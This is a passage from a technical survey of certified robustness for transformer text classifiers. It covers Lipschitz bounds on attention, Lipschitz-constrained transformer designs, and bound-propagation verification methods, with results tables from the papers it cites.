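The table gives the values of these formulas for $\|V\|=1$, $\|A\|R^2=100$ and a text of 100 tokens. It also includes the formula $\|V\|(\sqrt n+2\sqrt n\,\|A\|R^2)$ from *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025).

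| Upper bound on the constant of one head | Value |
|---|---|
| Independent of length | about $2\times10^{89}$ |
| Castin and colleagues, main statement | 3,468 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 2,010 |
| Castin and colleagues, appendix | 1,741 |

Yudin and colleagues present their formula as an improvement by a constant factor. It improves on the main statement, but for these numbers the version in the appendix is already better than theirs. When $A$ is scaled to match these numbers, the example with three vectors at right angles has a slope of 100, so the worst-case constant for that $A$ lies between 100 and 1,741.

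*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives another bound with a factor of $\sqrt n$. In the same notation, it is $(1+8\sqrt n\,D^2\|A\|)\|V\|$, where $D$ limits the norm of the whole input matrix instead of the length of each vector. If all the vectors point the same way, $D^2$ is $n$ times $R^2$, so this bound can grow as fast as $n^{1.5}$.

### Slopes on ordinary text

Text doesn't usually consist of one odd token and many copies of another, so Castin and colleagues also tested attention on ordinary text. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and AG-News into passages of 2 to 100 tokens, ten for each even length, and ran them through BERT and GPT-2. For each passage, they computed the local slope of an attention layer, the largest factor by which the layer stretches a tiny change to its input vectors.

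In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew with text length $n$ roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times as long has twice the slope, compared with four times in the worst case. The slope did grow like $\sqrt n$ on inputs built to be harmful, which for BERT used vectors of about the same magnitude as real ones.

In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, the slope could grow faster than $\sqrt n$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound allows for changes in the size of the vectors through $R$. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so the typical size of its vectors changes with the length of the text.

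Like adversarial accuracy, these measurements of attention's steepness cover only the inputs someone tried. Attention may be steeper at an altered version of the same text, so the measurements can't be used in the formula for a certified radius.

### Local bounds from the attention weights

The bounds so far use only the sizes of the vectors and matrices. Yudin and colleagues tighten them by also accounting for how a layer distributes its attention on a particular input. Small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights if a position puts nearly all its weight on one vector or spreads it evenly over many. The weights are most sensitive when two vectors split the weight equally.

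To measure this sensitivity, Yudin and colleagues take the largest weight $p_1$ and the second largest $p_2$ at a position and compute

$$g=p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$$

They prove that $g$ is an upper bound on how much the softmax can scale a small change in the scores. Two weights of 0.5 give $g=0.5$, the largest possible value. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.03, and 100 equal weights give 0.01. In ViT-L, a large transformer for images, this estimate exceeds the exact value by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier formula they tested.

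Their bound on the slope of one attention head is then

$$\|V\|\left(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\,g_{\max}\right)$$

where $X$ is the matrix with the input vectors as rows, $P$ is the matrix of weights and $g_{\max}$ is the largest $g$ at any position. For the inputs 0, 100 and −100, it gives about 13,300, twice the actual slope and less than half the value from the bound of Castin and colleagues. It can grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is worse than a square root, but small values of $g$ can more than make up for that. On 5,000 images, each cut into 196 patches, it was lower on average than every earlier bound that Yudin and colleagues compared it with.

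The margin argument needs a constant that holds all the way from the original text to the altered one. A bound at one input is not enough, because the slope can change abruptly nearby. In the example with $s=100$, the slope is about 68 when the first input is 0.05 and 6,667 when it is 0, so using only the first slope would badly underestimate the effect of moving the input from 0.05 to 0. Yudin and colleagues note that their bound can be extended to a neighbourhood because the softmax is continuous, but this requires the largest $g$ that any input in the neighbourhood can produce. If an edit can bring two vectors into a tie for a position's attention, the largest $g$ is 0.5 and most of the gain is lost.

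They also tried training a model to have smaller slopes by adding a penalty on $g$ to the loss. The penalty pushes each position to concentrate its attention on one vector or spread it widely. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Both attacks may change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, and AutoAttack is the stronger one.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
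|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05 | 27.47 | 2.10 |
| With the penalty | 88.83 | 32.58 | 3.62 |

The penalty considerably reduced the whole network's slope at the test images, but the model still failed on more than 96% of them under AutoAttack. Verified accuracy for changes of this size therefore can't exceed 3.62%. At least for images, making standard attention somewhat less steep is evidently not enough to make a model robust.

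### Multiplying over twelve layers

Even a moderate Lipschitz constant for each layer gives an enormous bound for a whole network. A transformer adds the output of each attention layer to its input, so if attention has a constant of $L$, the sum has a constant of at most $1+L$. Over twelve layers, the bound is $1.1^{12}$, or about 3, for $L=0.1$ and $11^{12}$, or about 3 trillion, for $L=10$. For the table's value of 1,741, it is about $8\times10^{38}$.

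These products leave out the other heads, the ordinary layers and the normalisation. BERT normalises twice in each of its twelve layers, and at a factor of a million each, the 24 normalisations contribute a factor of $10^{144}$. Dividing a normal margin by any of the larger numbers gives a radius much smaller than the distance an embedding moves when even one token is replaced, so the certificate covers only the original text.

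As with deeper convolutional networks, the product of the layers' constants can far exceed the network's true constant. Suppose a network has twelve layers, none of which adds its input back to its output, and in each layer all 100 positions attend only to the first vector. Moving the first input vector by 1 moves all 100 outputs of the first layer by 1, a total Euclidean distance of 10, so that layer has a constant of 10. The second layer's outputs also move by 1 each, so the total distance stays at 10, and the same holds for the remaining ten layers. The twelve layers together have a constant of 10, but multiplying their separate constants gives $10^{12}$.

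Finding the exact constant of a whole network would avoid this waste, but Castin and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for simple networks without attention. Relying on bounded inputs is also difficult because, as Kim and colleagues mention, the set of vectors that can reach a layer depends on the weights of the layers before it, so the range has to be worked out separately for each layer.

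A useful certificate for a deep transformer therefore needs either layers whose Lipschitz constants stay close to 1, for example through a modified form of attention, or a method that tracks the possible changes through several layers together.

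## Lipschitz transformers, and the step from vectors to edits

Several groups have changed the attention formula, or limited a transformer's weights during training, to give the network a known Lipschitz constant. Almost all of this work compares two sequences with the same number of vectors. A certificate for edits also has to cover insertions and deletions, which change that number.

### Attention by distance

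After proving that dot-product attention has no global constant, Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement called *L2 attention*. It scores two positions by the distance between query and key:

$$u_{ij}=-\frac{\|Qx_i-Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{k}}$$

A softmax then turns the scores into weights as before. Expanding the square gives twice the dot product, minus the squared length of the key, minus the squared length of the query. The query's length is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax, and the main change is a penalty on long keys.

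This fixes the earlier example with inputs $0$, $s$ and $-s$. With dot products, the slope of the first output was 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. With L2 attention and all matrices equal to 1, a direct calculation gives a slope of almost exactly 1 in both cases, and at most 1.65 for any $s$. The slope stays small because the first input is at distance zero from itself, while the other two get weights proportional to $e^{-s^2}$, which shrink much faster than $s^2$ grows.

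The fix only works if queries and keys use the same matrix. Suppose the query is $x$ and the key is $2x$, and the inputs are 20, 15 and 5. The first query is then 20, and the keys are 40, 30 and 10. The second and third keys are equally close to that query, so they share nearly all the weight, and the slope is 100. Multiplying all the inputs by ten raises the slope to 10,000. Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention has no global Lipschitz constant for arbitrary $Q$ and $K$, and that setting $Q=K$ is enough to give it one.

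Their bounds still grow with the number of vectors $n$. Apart from the norms of the weight matrices, they are

$$4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt k}\left(4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1\right)$$

where $\phi(x)=xe^{x+1}$, so its inverse grows slightly more slowly than a logarithm. The formula on the left measures changes by their largest entry, and the one on the right by Euclidean distance. For one head with $k=64$ and all weight norms equal to 1, they give:

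| Vectors | Largest entry | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.8 | 73.8 |

The logarithm appears because many distant vectors can together receive half the weight even if each receives very little. The more vectors there are, the further away they can be and still together receive half.

In their slides *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) call such bounds vacuous for texts of thousands of tokens. They say the bounds grow as $n\log n$, which is faster than either formula, but their conclusion is reasonable for a deep network. If each of twelve layers adds attention with a Lipschitz constant of 17.8 to its input, the combined bound is about $2\times10^{15}$.

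Kim and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on a character-level task, predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. They trained models of 2 to 18 layers at a fixed learning rate. The best loss (lower is better) was 1.017 with dot-product attention and 1.008 with L2 attention. Dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers, while L2 models trained at every depth. When L2 attention was divided by its bound, so that its Lipschitz constant was at most 1, the best loss was 1.029, and the model needed 16 layers to reach it.

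Limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention therefore had little drawback, but these models have no robustness certificate. Kim and colleagues constrained only the attention. Even when attention has a constant of 1, adding its output to its input can double a change, and sixteen doublings multiply the change by 65,536.

### Cosine attention and smaller scores

LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and colleagues published in 2023, replaces every component whose Lipschitz constant could be arbitrarily large. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the model uses scaled cosine similarity for the attention scores, and replaces layer normalisation with a step that centres each vector without dividing by its standard deviation. It also weights what each layer adds to its input.

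Cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, so it is steep near zero and needs a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep its slope finite. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that LipsFormer's official code sets $\varepsilon$ to 0, which may leave the model without a finite Lipschitz bound. With their own choice of $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and their other settings, the published formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 390 million for a single attention layer whose weight matrices all have norm 1.

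Newhouse and colleagues build on a different approach, by Large and colleagues (2024), which keeps the dot product but divides it by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. They measure a vector by its *RMS norm*, its ordinary length divided by $\sqrt d$. If queries and keys have an RMS norm of at most 1, their dot product is at most $d$, so the scores lie between −1 and 1. If the value vectors have the same limit, attention has a constant of 1 with respect to its queries, keys and values. All three come from the same input, so the layer divides its output by 3.

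This constant doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the distance between two sequences is the largest RMS change at any position. If one input vector moves by 1 and each of the $n$ outputs also moves by 1, the distance between the output sequences is still 1, whereas the Euclidean distance would be $\sqrt n$.

### Accuracy at each bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained whole transformers with a limit on every weight matrix. After each training step, they either scaled the matrix down or shrank it in the directions in which it stretched vectors most. They also removed layer normalisation and divided the activation function by its steepest slope.

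They also change how each layer combines its output with its input. With $N$ such steps in the network, each one computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

where the block is an attention or feed-forward layer. If every block has a constant of 1, so does the whole network, at any depth. If every block has a constant of 10, 24 steps give a bound of about 2,100, compared with about $10^{25}$ for ordinary addition.

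In the main test, models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text. The table shows the share of tokens they predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | 39.4 |
| Constrained | 10 | 21.2 |
| Constrained | $10^{105}$ | 34.8 |
| Constrained | $10^{110}$ | 36.5 |
| Constrained | $10^{134}$ | 36.2 |
| Constrained, four times as much training text | $10^{264}$ | 39.5 |
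| LipsFormer, adapted to text | $10^{130}$ | 30.1 |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy, and the one that matched the baseline has a bound too large for any certificate. This larger bound is probably very loose. Without normalisation, the calculation must allow for vectors that grow from layer to layer, and attention's constant grows with the product of their sizes. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of that model's vectors was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

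A much smaller character-level model, with about 2 million parameters and three layers, did better. On Shakespeare's text, it predicted 60% of the next characters correctly with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned. A model can therefore have a small Lipschitz constant and still predict characters well, at least when the network is shallow and the dataset is small. Classifying a news item may need less precision than predicting its next token, so the losses in the table may not carry over to classifiers.

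A proof based on such a bound would have to use the actual weights, because one of the methods for limiting weights is approximate, and in practice the weights exceeded their limit by about 10%. The bound also applies to the RMS norm of the change in all the scores, so with four classes the margin can change by up to 2.8 times the bound.

### Why the largest change at one position is the wrong distance

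The distance that removes the dependence on length causes a problem for text because it counts only the largest change to any token's embedding. Replacing one token can move the input by as much as $D$, the greatest distance between any two embeddings, and replacing every token can move it no further.

If a text's margin is large enough to certify it against any single substitution, the same inequality certifies it against any number of substitutions. The classifier must then give the same answer to every text of that length, which a useful classifier can't do, however small its Lipschitz constant is. These bounds therefore can't be used directly as certificates for arbitrary substitutions. They could still cover replacements with very similar embeddings, and the certificate would then hold even if every token were replaced this way.

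A certificate that counts edits needs a distance that adds up the changes at different positions, such as the ERP distance in LipsLev. Attention is harder to bound under such a distance, because one changed vector can affect the output at every position and these changes add up.

### Certified image models without attention

Most attempts to certify transformers through their Lipschitz constants have used images, where the number of vectors is fixed. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing a vision transformer with L2 attention to have a low constant leaves its ordinary and certified accuracy very low. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tested Lipschitz transformers on small images, and none outperformed a convolutional network of the same configuration. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention with shifts because the constant of L2 attention depends on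 the size of the input.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses shifts to build certified image models with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. Its largest reported gain in certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models on ImageNet was 8 points, at a radius of 1 in pixel distance.

The one-dimensional shift splits each vector into three parts, then moves one part a position to the right, moves another a position to the left, and leaves the third in place. Parts that leave one end re-enter at the other. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly. Matrices that also preserve distances then mix the parts of each vector. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges, the only ones that preserve distances are shifts, possibly with a change of sign.

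The shift is not specific to images. In a text, an inserted token would affect three vectors after one layer and five after two, much as in a convolution. Attention could spread the token's effect to every position at once. Hu and colleagues' constant of 1 applies to pairs of inputs of equal size, so insertions would need a separate proof, which would be complicated by the position information that Hu and colleagues add to the vectors.

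No transformer text classifier seems to have a certificate of this kind for edits. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody appears to have certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, even for images. *WARP* does work on text transformers, but its constant is

$$L=\|\tilde W\|\cdot\|W_c\|\cdot L_\sigma$$

which covers one repaired weight matrix, an activation function and the final classifier. The certificate starts from a vector that the attention layers have already produced. It doesn't limit how far an edit to the text can move that vector.

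### An insertion changes every later position

Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the existing methods for transformers are hard to extend from vector distances to edit distance. Position information is one reason.

Many transformers add a vector $p_i$ to the embedding at position $i$. If someone types a c in front of "rate", the inputs change as follows:

| Position | "rate" | "crate" |
|---|---|---|
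| 1 | r + $p_1$ | c + $p_1$ |
| 2 | a + $p_2$ | r + $p_2$ |
| 3 | t + $p_3$ | a + $p_3$ |
| 4 | e + $p_4$ | t + $p_4$ |
| 5 | – | e + $p_5$ |

Every character differs if we compare the texts position by position, and every position vector differs if we match each letter with itself, so none of the original inputs remains.

The original transformer used sine and cosine waves as position vectors. With 512 entries, such a vector has length 16, and moving one position changes it by about 3.7. Matching the four letters of "rate" with themselves after the insertion therefore adds about 15 to the distance, on top of what the new letter adds. For a text of 100 characters, the same insertion adds about 370. The bound for the embedding layer therefore grows with the length of the text, unlike in LipsLev. The trained network may largely ignore a shift by one position, but a proof would have to establish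 that.

Relative positions reduce the problem. With rotary embeddings, for example, an insertion at the front doesn't affect the position information between the original characters, because the distances between them stay the same. An insertion in the middle still changes some distances. Adding an s to "rate" to make "raste" moves the r and a one step further from the t and e, which changes four of the six distances. In a text of 100 characters, an insertion in the middle changes 2,500 of the 4,950 distances.

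Those changes aren't necessarily small, because the fastest-turning parts of a rotary embedding rotate by 57 degrees per position. A design that treats all distances of eight or more alike would avoid most of them. An insertion would then affect the relative positions of at most 28 pairs of original characters, however long the text is.

Leaving out position information isn't a good solution. Without it, a transformer that lets every character attend to every other and averages its final vectors gives "rate" and "tear" exactly the same scores.

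The ERP distance also fails for attention, even without position vectors. Inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance, which is harmless in LipsLev's network because a zero adds nothing to a sum. In attention, the zero vector still receives some of the weight. Take the sequence (1, 1), and let the attention score of two inputs be their product. Both outputs are 1. Adding a third input of 0 lowers them to 0.84, although the ERP distance between the two sequences is zero. No Lipschitz constant can hold when the output changes at zero distance, so an edit certificate for attention needs a distance that adds a fixed positive amount for every inserted vector.

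### How much weight one token can take

If attention is uniform, it averages its inputs, so one edit has little effect. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that one edit changes each entry in the average of $m$ one-hot vectors by at most $2/m$, which is 0.01 for a text of 200 characters. (A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position for its character and zeros elsewhere.)

Real attention can concentrate on one token. If all scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, a token gets the most weight when its own score is $b$ and all the others are $-b$. Its share among $n$ tokens is then

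$$\frac{e^b}{e^b+(n-1)e^{-b}}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2b}}$$

This follows directly from the softmax formula and gives these maximum shares:

| Limit on scores, $b$ | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |

If the model uses no position information, the effect of an insertion on one attention output is easy to bound. A new token with weight $w$ scales all the other weights by $1-w$, so the output becomes $(1-w)$ times the old output plus $w$ times the new token's value vector. If value vectors have length at most 1, the output moves by at most $2w$. With 200 original tokens, this bound is 0.07 for $b=1$ and 1.98 for $b=5$, and no change of any kind could move the output by more than 2.

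This is already an edit bound for a classifier that pools its vectors in a single attention step with a fixed query. A full attention layer has a separate query at every position, so the changes at the original positions add up to at most $2e^{2b}$ for any text length. This limit is about 15 for $b=1$ and 44,000 for $b=5$. Later layers would multiply these amounts.

The row for $b=1$ describes the attention of Large and colleagues with unit norms. This attention has a small constant because it can't concentrate. No token can get more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the weight of another. This may partly explain why tightly constrained transformers predict text poorly, since predicting text often requires copying or comparing particular words. Newhouse and colleagues allow larger norms in their more accurate models, which permits sharper attention but raises the bound.

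### One symbol in a very long text

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn proved that replacing one symbol before the last position changes a transformer's output vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$, the length of the text. This is because the attention scores in every layer lie between $-b$ and $b$, which limits each token's share of the attention to $e^{2b}/n$.

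The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed as the text gets longer, that the position vectors are bounded, and that the layers between the attention steps are Lipschitz. The last condition excludes layer normalisation without a positive $\varepsilon$. The theorem covers only substitutions, so the problem of shifted positions does not arise.

Every such transformer is therefore insensitive to any single substitution in a long enough text. Certification needs a small constant of this kind, but the text may have to be extremely long to get it. The largest possible share of a single token falls to 1% at about 730 tokens with $b=1$, and at about 2.2 million with $b=5$. Trained models have much larger values of $b$. The comparison of bounds for standard attention assumed $\|A\|R^2=100$, which allows scores up to 100, and $e^{2b}$ is then about $7\times10^{86}$.

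### Every text classifier has a finite constant

The third premise in the argument against transformers is that attention makes the network's Lipschitz constant infinite. This is false for edit distance whenever the classifier's scores are bounded. Attention can be arbitrarily steep over tiny distances between vectors, but two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so bounded scores can change by only a bounded amount per edit. For probabilities, this gives a trivial constant of 2.

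That constant certifies nothing, and a better estimate would not help for an ordinary BERT, because even the exact constant is useless. The exact constant for a pair of classes is the largest change in their margin that one edit causes in any text, since every longer change is a chain of single edits.

The four one-character attacks from the ICLR slides are enough to prove it. The attack on the headline about Spanish elections reduced the margin of World over Sci/Tech by at least 1.97. The other three reduced the margins of Sports over World by about 1.08, Business over Sci/Tech by at least 1.88, and Sci/Tech over Sports by at least 1.99.

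Each of the four classes now has a rival class for which the constant exceeds 1. No text can have a margin above 1, so the global method gives every text a certified radius of 0, even texts whose predicted class no single edit could change. A tighter analysis of attention can't change this, because the constants exceed 1 on four real edits.

Using raw scores instead of probabilities avoids the limit of 1 but helps little. For the headline, the raw margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and the edit lowered it by at least 11.8. The global constant therefore can't certify even one edit unless the odds of World over Sci/Tech exceed 130,000 to 1. The required odds are probably higher, since the worst edit to any text would lower the margin more than this one did.

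A global certificate therefore requires a transformer whose training limits the effect of every edit to every text, as LipsLev does for convolutions. A proof for an existing transformer has to use bounds that hold only near the text in question.

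## Certifying a transformer from its word embeddings onward

Bound propagation certifies one text at a time, so it doesn't need a global Lipschitz constant. It starts from a set of vectors around the text's embeddings and computes bounds layer by layer, ending with a bound on the classification margin. Researchers have applied this method to transformers since 2020, but the sets they use generally leave out the embeddings that a typo produces.

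### Balls and word lists

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first such method for transformers. They choose a set $P$ of one or two positions in the text and let the embedding at each of them move by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } i\in P,\qquad x_i'=x_i\ \text{ for all other } i$$

Each chosen embedding can be anywhere in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around its original value. The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the proof succeeds, so here it is a distance between vectors, not a number of edits.

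Other certificates replace the ball with a list of permitted words, usually synonyms, for each position. In both cases the altered text has as many vectors as the original.

### Two linear limits for every value

Earlier work on convolutional text models used interval bounds, which do not account for the way many values in the network vary together because they depend on the same input. Shi and colleagues instead bound each value above and below with linear functions of the altered embeddings.

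Linear bounds stay linear after multiplication by a weight matrix, but a ReLU has to be approximated with new linear bounds. For example, if its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and $(x+1)/2$.

At the end of the network, the margin has a lower limit of the form $a\cdot x_i'+b$, where $x_i'$ is the altered embedding. Its smallest value in the ball is

$$a\cdot x_i+b-\varepsilon\|a\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

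If this is positive, the prediction is certified. The method repeats the calculation with larger and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ to find the radius.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because its scores and its weighted averages are both products of uncertain quantities.

Suppose that $x$ lies between 1 and 3, and $y$ between 2 and 4. Interval bounds only tell us that $xy$ lies between 2 and 12. For general ranges $[l_x,u_x]$ and $[l_y,u_y]$, Shi and colleagues use two planes:

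$$l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y$$

The lower bound holds because $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ can't be negative, and the upper bound holds because $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ can't be either. In the example, the bounds are $2x+y-2$ and $4x+y-4$.

The planes help when $x$ and $y$ depend on the same input. Let $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. The product is then $6+t-t^2$, which ranges from 4 to 6.25. The planes become $5+t$ and $7+3t$, which give limits of 4 and 10. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is still much too high.

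### The softmax

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into steps. They bound each exponential, add the results, bound the reciprocal of the sum and multiply it by each exponential. Treating these steps separately loses the connection between the numerator and the denominator.

If two tokens' scores each lie between −1 and 1, the first token's weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If we instead compute an interval for each step, the exponential of the first token's score lies between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum of the two exponentials between 0.74 and 5.44, which gives a range of 0.07 to 3.69 for the weight. A weight above 1 is impossible, but the intervals don't keep the information needed to rule it out. Linear bounds reduce this error but don't remove it.

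Attention also slows the calculation because every output depends on every position. Tracing the limits back through all pairs of positions took 140 to 181 seconds on small one-word tests. Shi and colleagues carry the limits forward through attention and backward through the other layers. This took 24 to 26 seconds and gave almost the same radii.

### Looser limits with every layer

They tested transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch on SST and on Yelp reviews. To get tighter limits, they removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which barely affected accuracy. The table gives Euclidean distances for changes to a single word, averaged over ten correctly classified sentences from each dataset. The "nearest harmful word" is the closest vocabulary entry that flips the prediction when it replaces the original word.

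| Data | Layers | Nearest harmful word | Linear limits | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.0000000007 |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 0.00027 |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.00000038 |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 0.0000000007 |

The nearest harmful word stays at about the same distance as layers are added, so the deeper networks don't seem much more fragile. But the share of that distance that the method can certify falls from 48% to 7% on Yelp.

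The gap between $xy$ and either plane, averaged over the ranges of $x$ and $y$, is the product of the two half-widths, which is 1 in the example. This is why the loss builds up from layer to layer. If looseness in one layer doubles both ranges in the next, the average gap there is four times as large.

The radii still carry information about the model. In one-layer networks, the words with the smallest radii relative to their embeddings included "terrible", "great" and "best", and the largest radii belonged mostly to full stops and "the". But Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

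### Zonotopes

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a method that represents the possible values as a *zonotope*. Every value is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, which each lie between −1 and 1 in the classical version. In the example, $x$ and $y$ already have this form, with $t$ as the shared unknown. Their product contains $-t^2$, which lies between −1 and 0, so we can write it as $-0.5+0.5e$ with a new unknown $e$. The product becomes $5.5+t+0.5e$ and lies between 4 and 7.

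Every multiplication adds unknowns, so DeepT merges some of them to keep the calculation manageable. It also uses the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Its "multi-norm" zonotopes can limit the combined size of several unknowns, which suits a Euclidean ball better than limiting each one separately.

Bonaert and colleagues report that the average radii certified by their method, DeepT, are 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but certifies no more. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower than the version of Shi and colleagues' method that combines forward and backward steps. Both comparisons may be right, since they seem to refer to different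 versions of that method.

### Better limits for the softmax and the product

GaLileo bounds the softmax in one step. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so the weight is greatest when the token's score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimums, and least in the opposite case. In the example with two tokens, this gives the correct range of 0.12 to 0.88. GaLileo then uses these extremes to construct linear lower and upper bounds on the weight, choosing the slope for each score separately.

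Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested networks with 3, 6 and 12 layers. These are average Euclidean radii for one word on Yelp, in networks with vectors of 128 entries:

| Layers | Shi and colleagues | GaLileo | DeepT | DeepT with GaLileo's softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.025 | 0.068 |

GaLileo's abstract reports a gain of up to 3.24 times over the method of Shi and colleagues, but the largest gain in the paper's main table is 2.91 times. At six layers, however, DeepT's radius is about 11 times GaLileo's. The two radii come from separate experiments, but the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain such a large difference. With zonotopes, the radius evidently shrinks much less as layers are added, though the running time is roughly doubled.

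Two papers from 2026 improve the limits on the product. The example has another valid upper plane besides $4x+y-4$, namely $2x+3y-6$. With $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$, this plane becomes $7-t$ and gives a limit of 8 instead of 10. Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also valid. A quarter of the first plane plus three quarters of the second gives a limit of 7, because the terms with $t$ cancel.

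Huang, Wei and colleagues used an optimiser to choose this mixture for every product in the network, aiming to raise the lower bound on the margin. In networks with up to three layers, average radii grew by at most about 10%, and a single check took up to 100 seconds instead of 21.

In May, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reached the same family of planes by another route. The lower of two upper planes $U_1$ and $U_2$ is always a valid limit, and we can write it as

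$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)$$

Existing methods for bounding a ReLU then apply. Replacing the ReLU with $\alpha(U_1-U_2)$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, gives the earlier weighted averages. Their method, BuFFeT, also optimises each $\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues tested it on SST and Yelp, measuring changes to one word by the sum of absolute differences. On one-layer networks it did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers and vectors of 512 entries, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as theirs. On TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers, the radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. These are the best cases among 140 tests per model, so the typical gain is smaller.

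*DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues) instead tightens the bounds on the ReLUs in the ordinary layers. They report certified radii up to 4.68 times as large on transformers, for about twice the computation.

Certified radii also shrink as more words are allowed to change at once. In three-layer SST networks, GaLileo certified an average radius of 0.149 when the two most sensitive words could change, and 0.047 when the five most sensitive could.

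### Exact answers for a simpler attention

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) avoids approximation by replacing the softmax with *sparsemax*, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is the value that makes the resulting weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 1 and 0.

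Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so an optimisation program can find the smallest input change that flips the prediction. Liao and colleagues did this for a lane-departure warning system that reads driving data. Their transformers were generally more accurate than simpler networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. The search takes too much computation for a model like BERT, and its result would not apply to a softmax transformer.

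### Synonyms and certified training

A list of permitted synonyms is closer to an actual attack than a ball around a word's embedding is. If each word of a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are $5^{20}$ versions of the sentence, or about 95 trillion. Bound propagation can enclose each word and its synonyms in one region and check all the versions together. Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. They report a high success rate on texts where trying every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

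If the attacker may replace only a few words, linear bounds make the worst replacements easy to find. For each position, we calculate how much each synonym reduces the lower bound on the margin and keep the largest drop. Suppose the bound is 1.2 for the original text and the drops are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Three replacements can reduce the bound by at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1, which leaves it above zero, so the text is safe against three replacements. Four could reduce it to zero, so the text cannot be proved safe against four.

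As with convolutional networks, including the worst-case margin in the training loss can make the bounds much tighter. In 2020, Xu and colleagues released auto_LiRPA, a library that applies linear bound propagation to almost any network. They used it to train small transformers in this way against synonym substitutions.

These models are small and learn for one fixed list of replacements. A certificate for the synonyms of "good" doesn't cover "goood".

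### Which texts lie inside the ball

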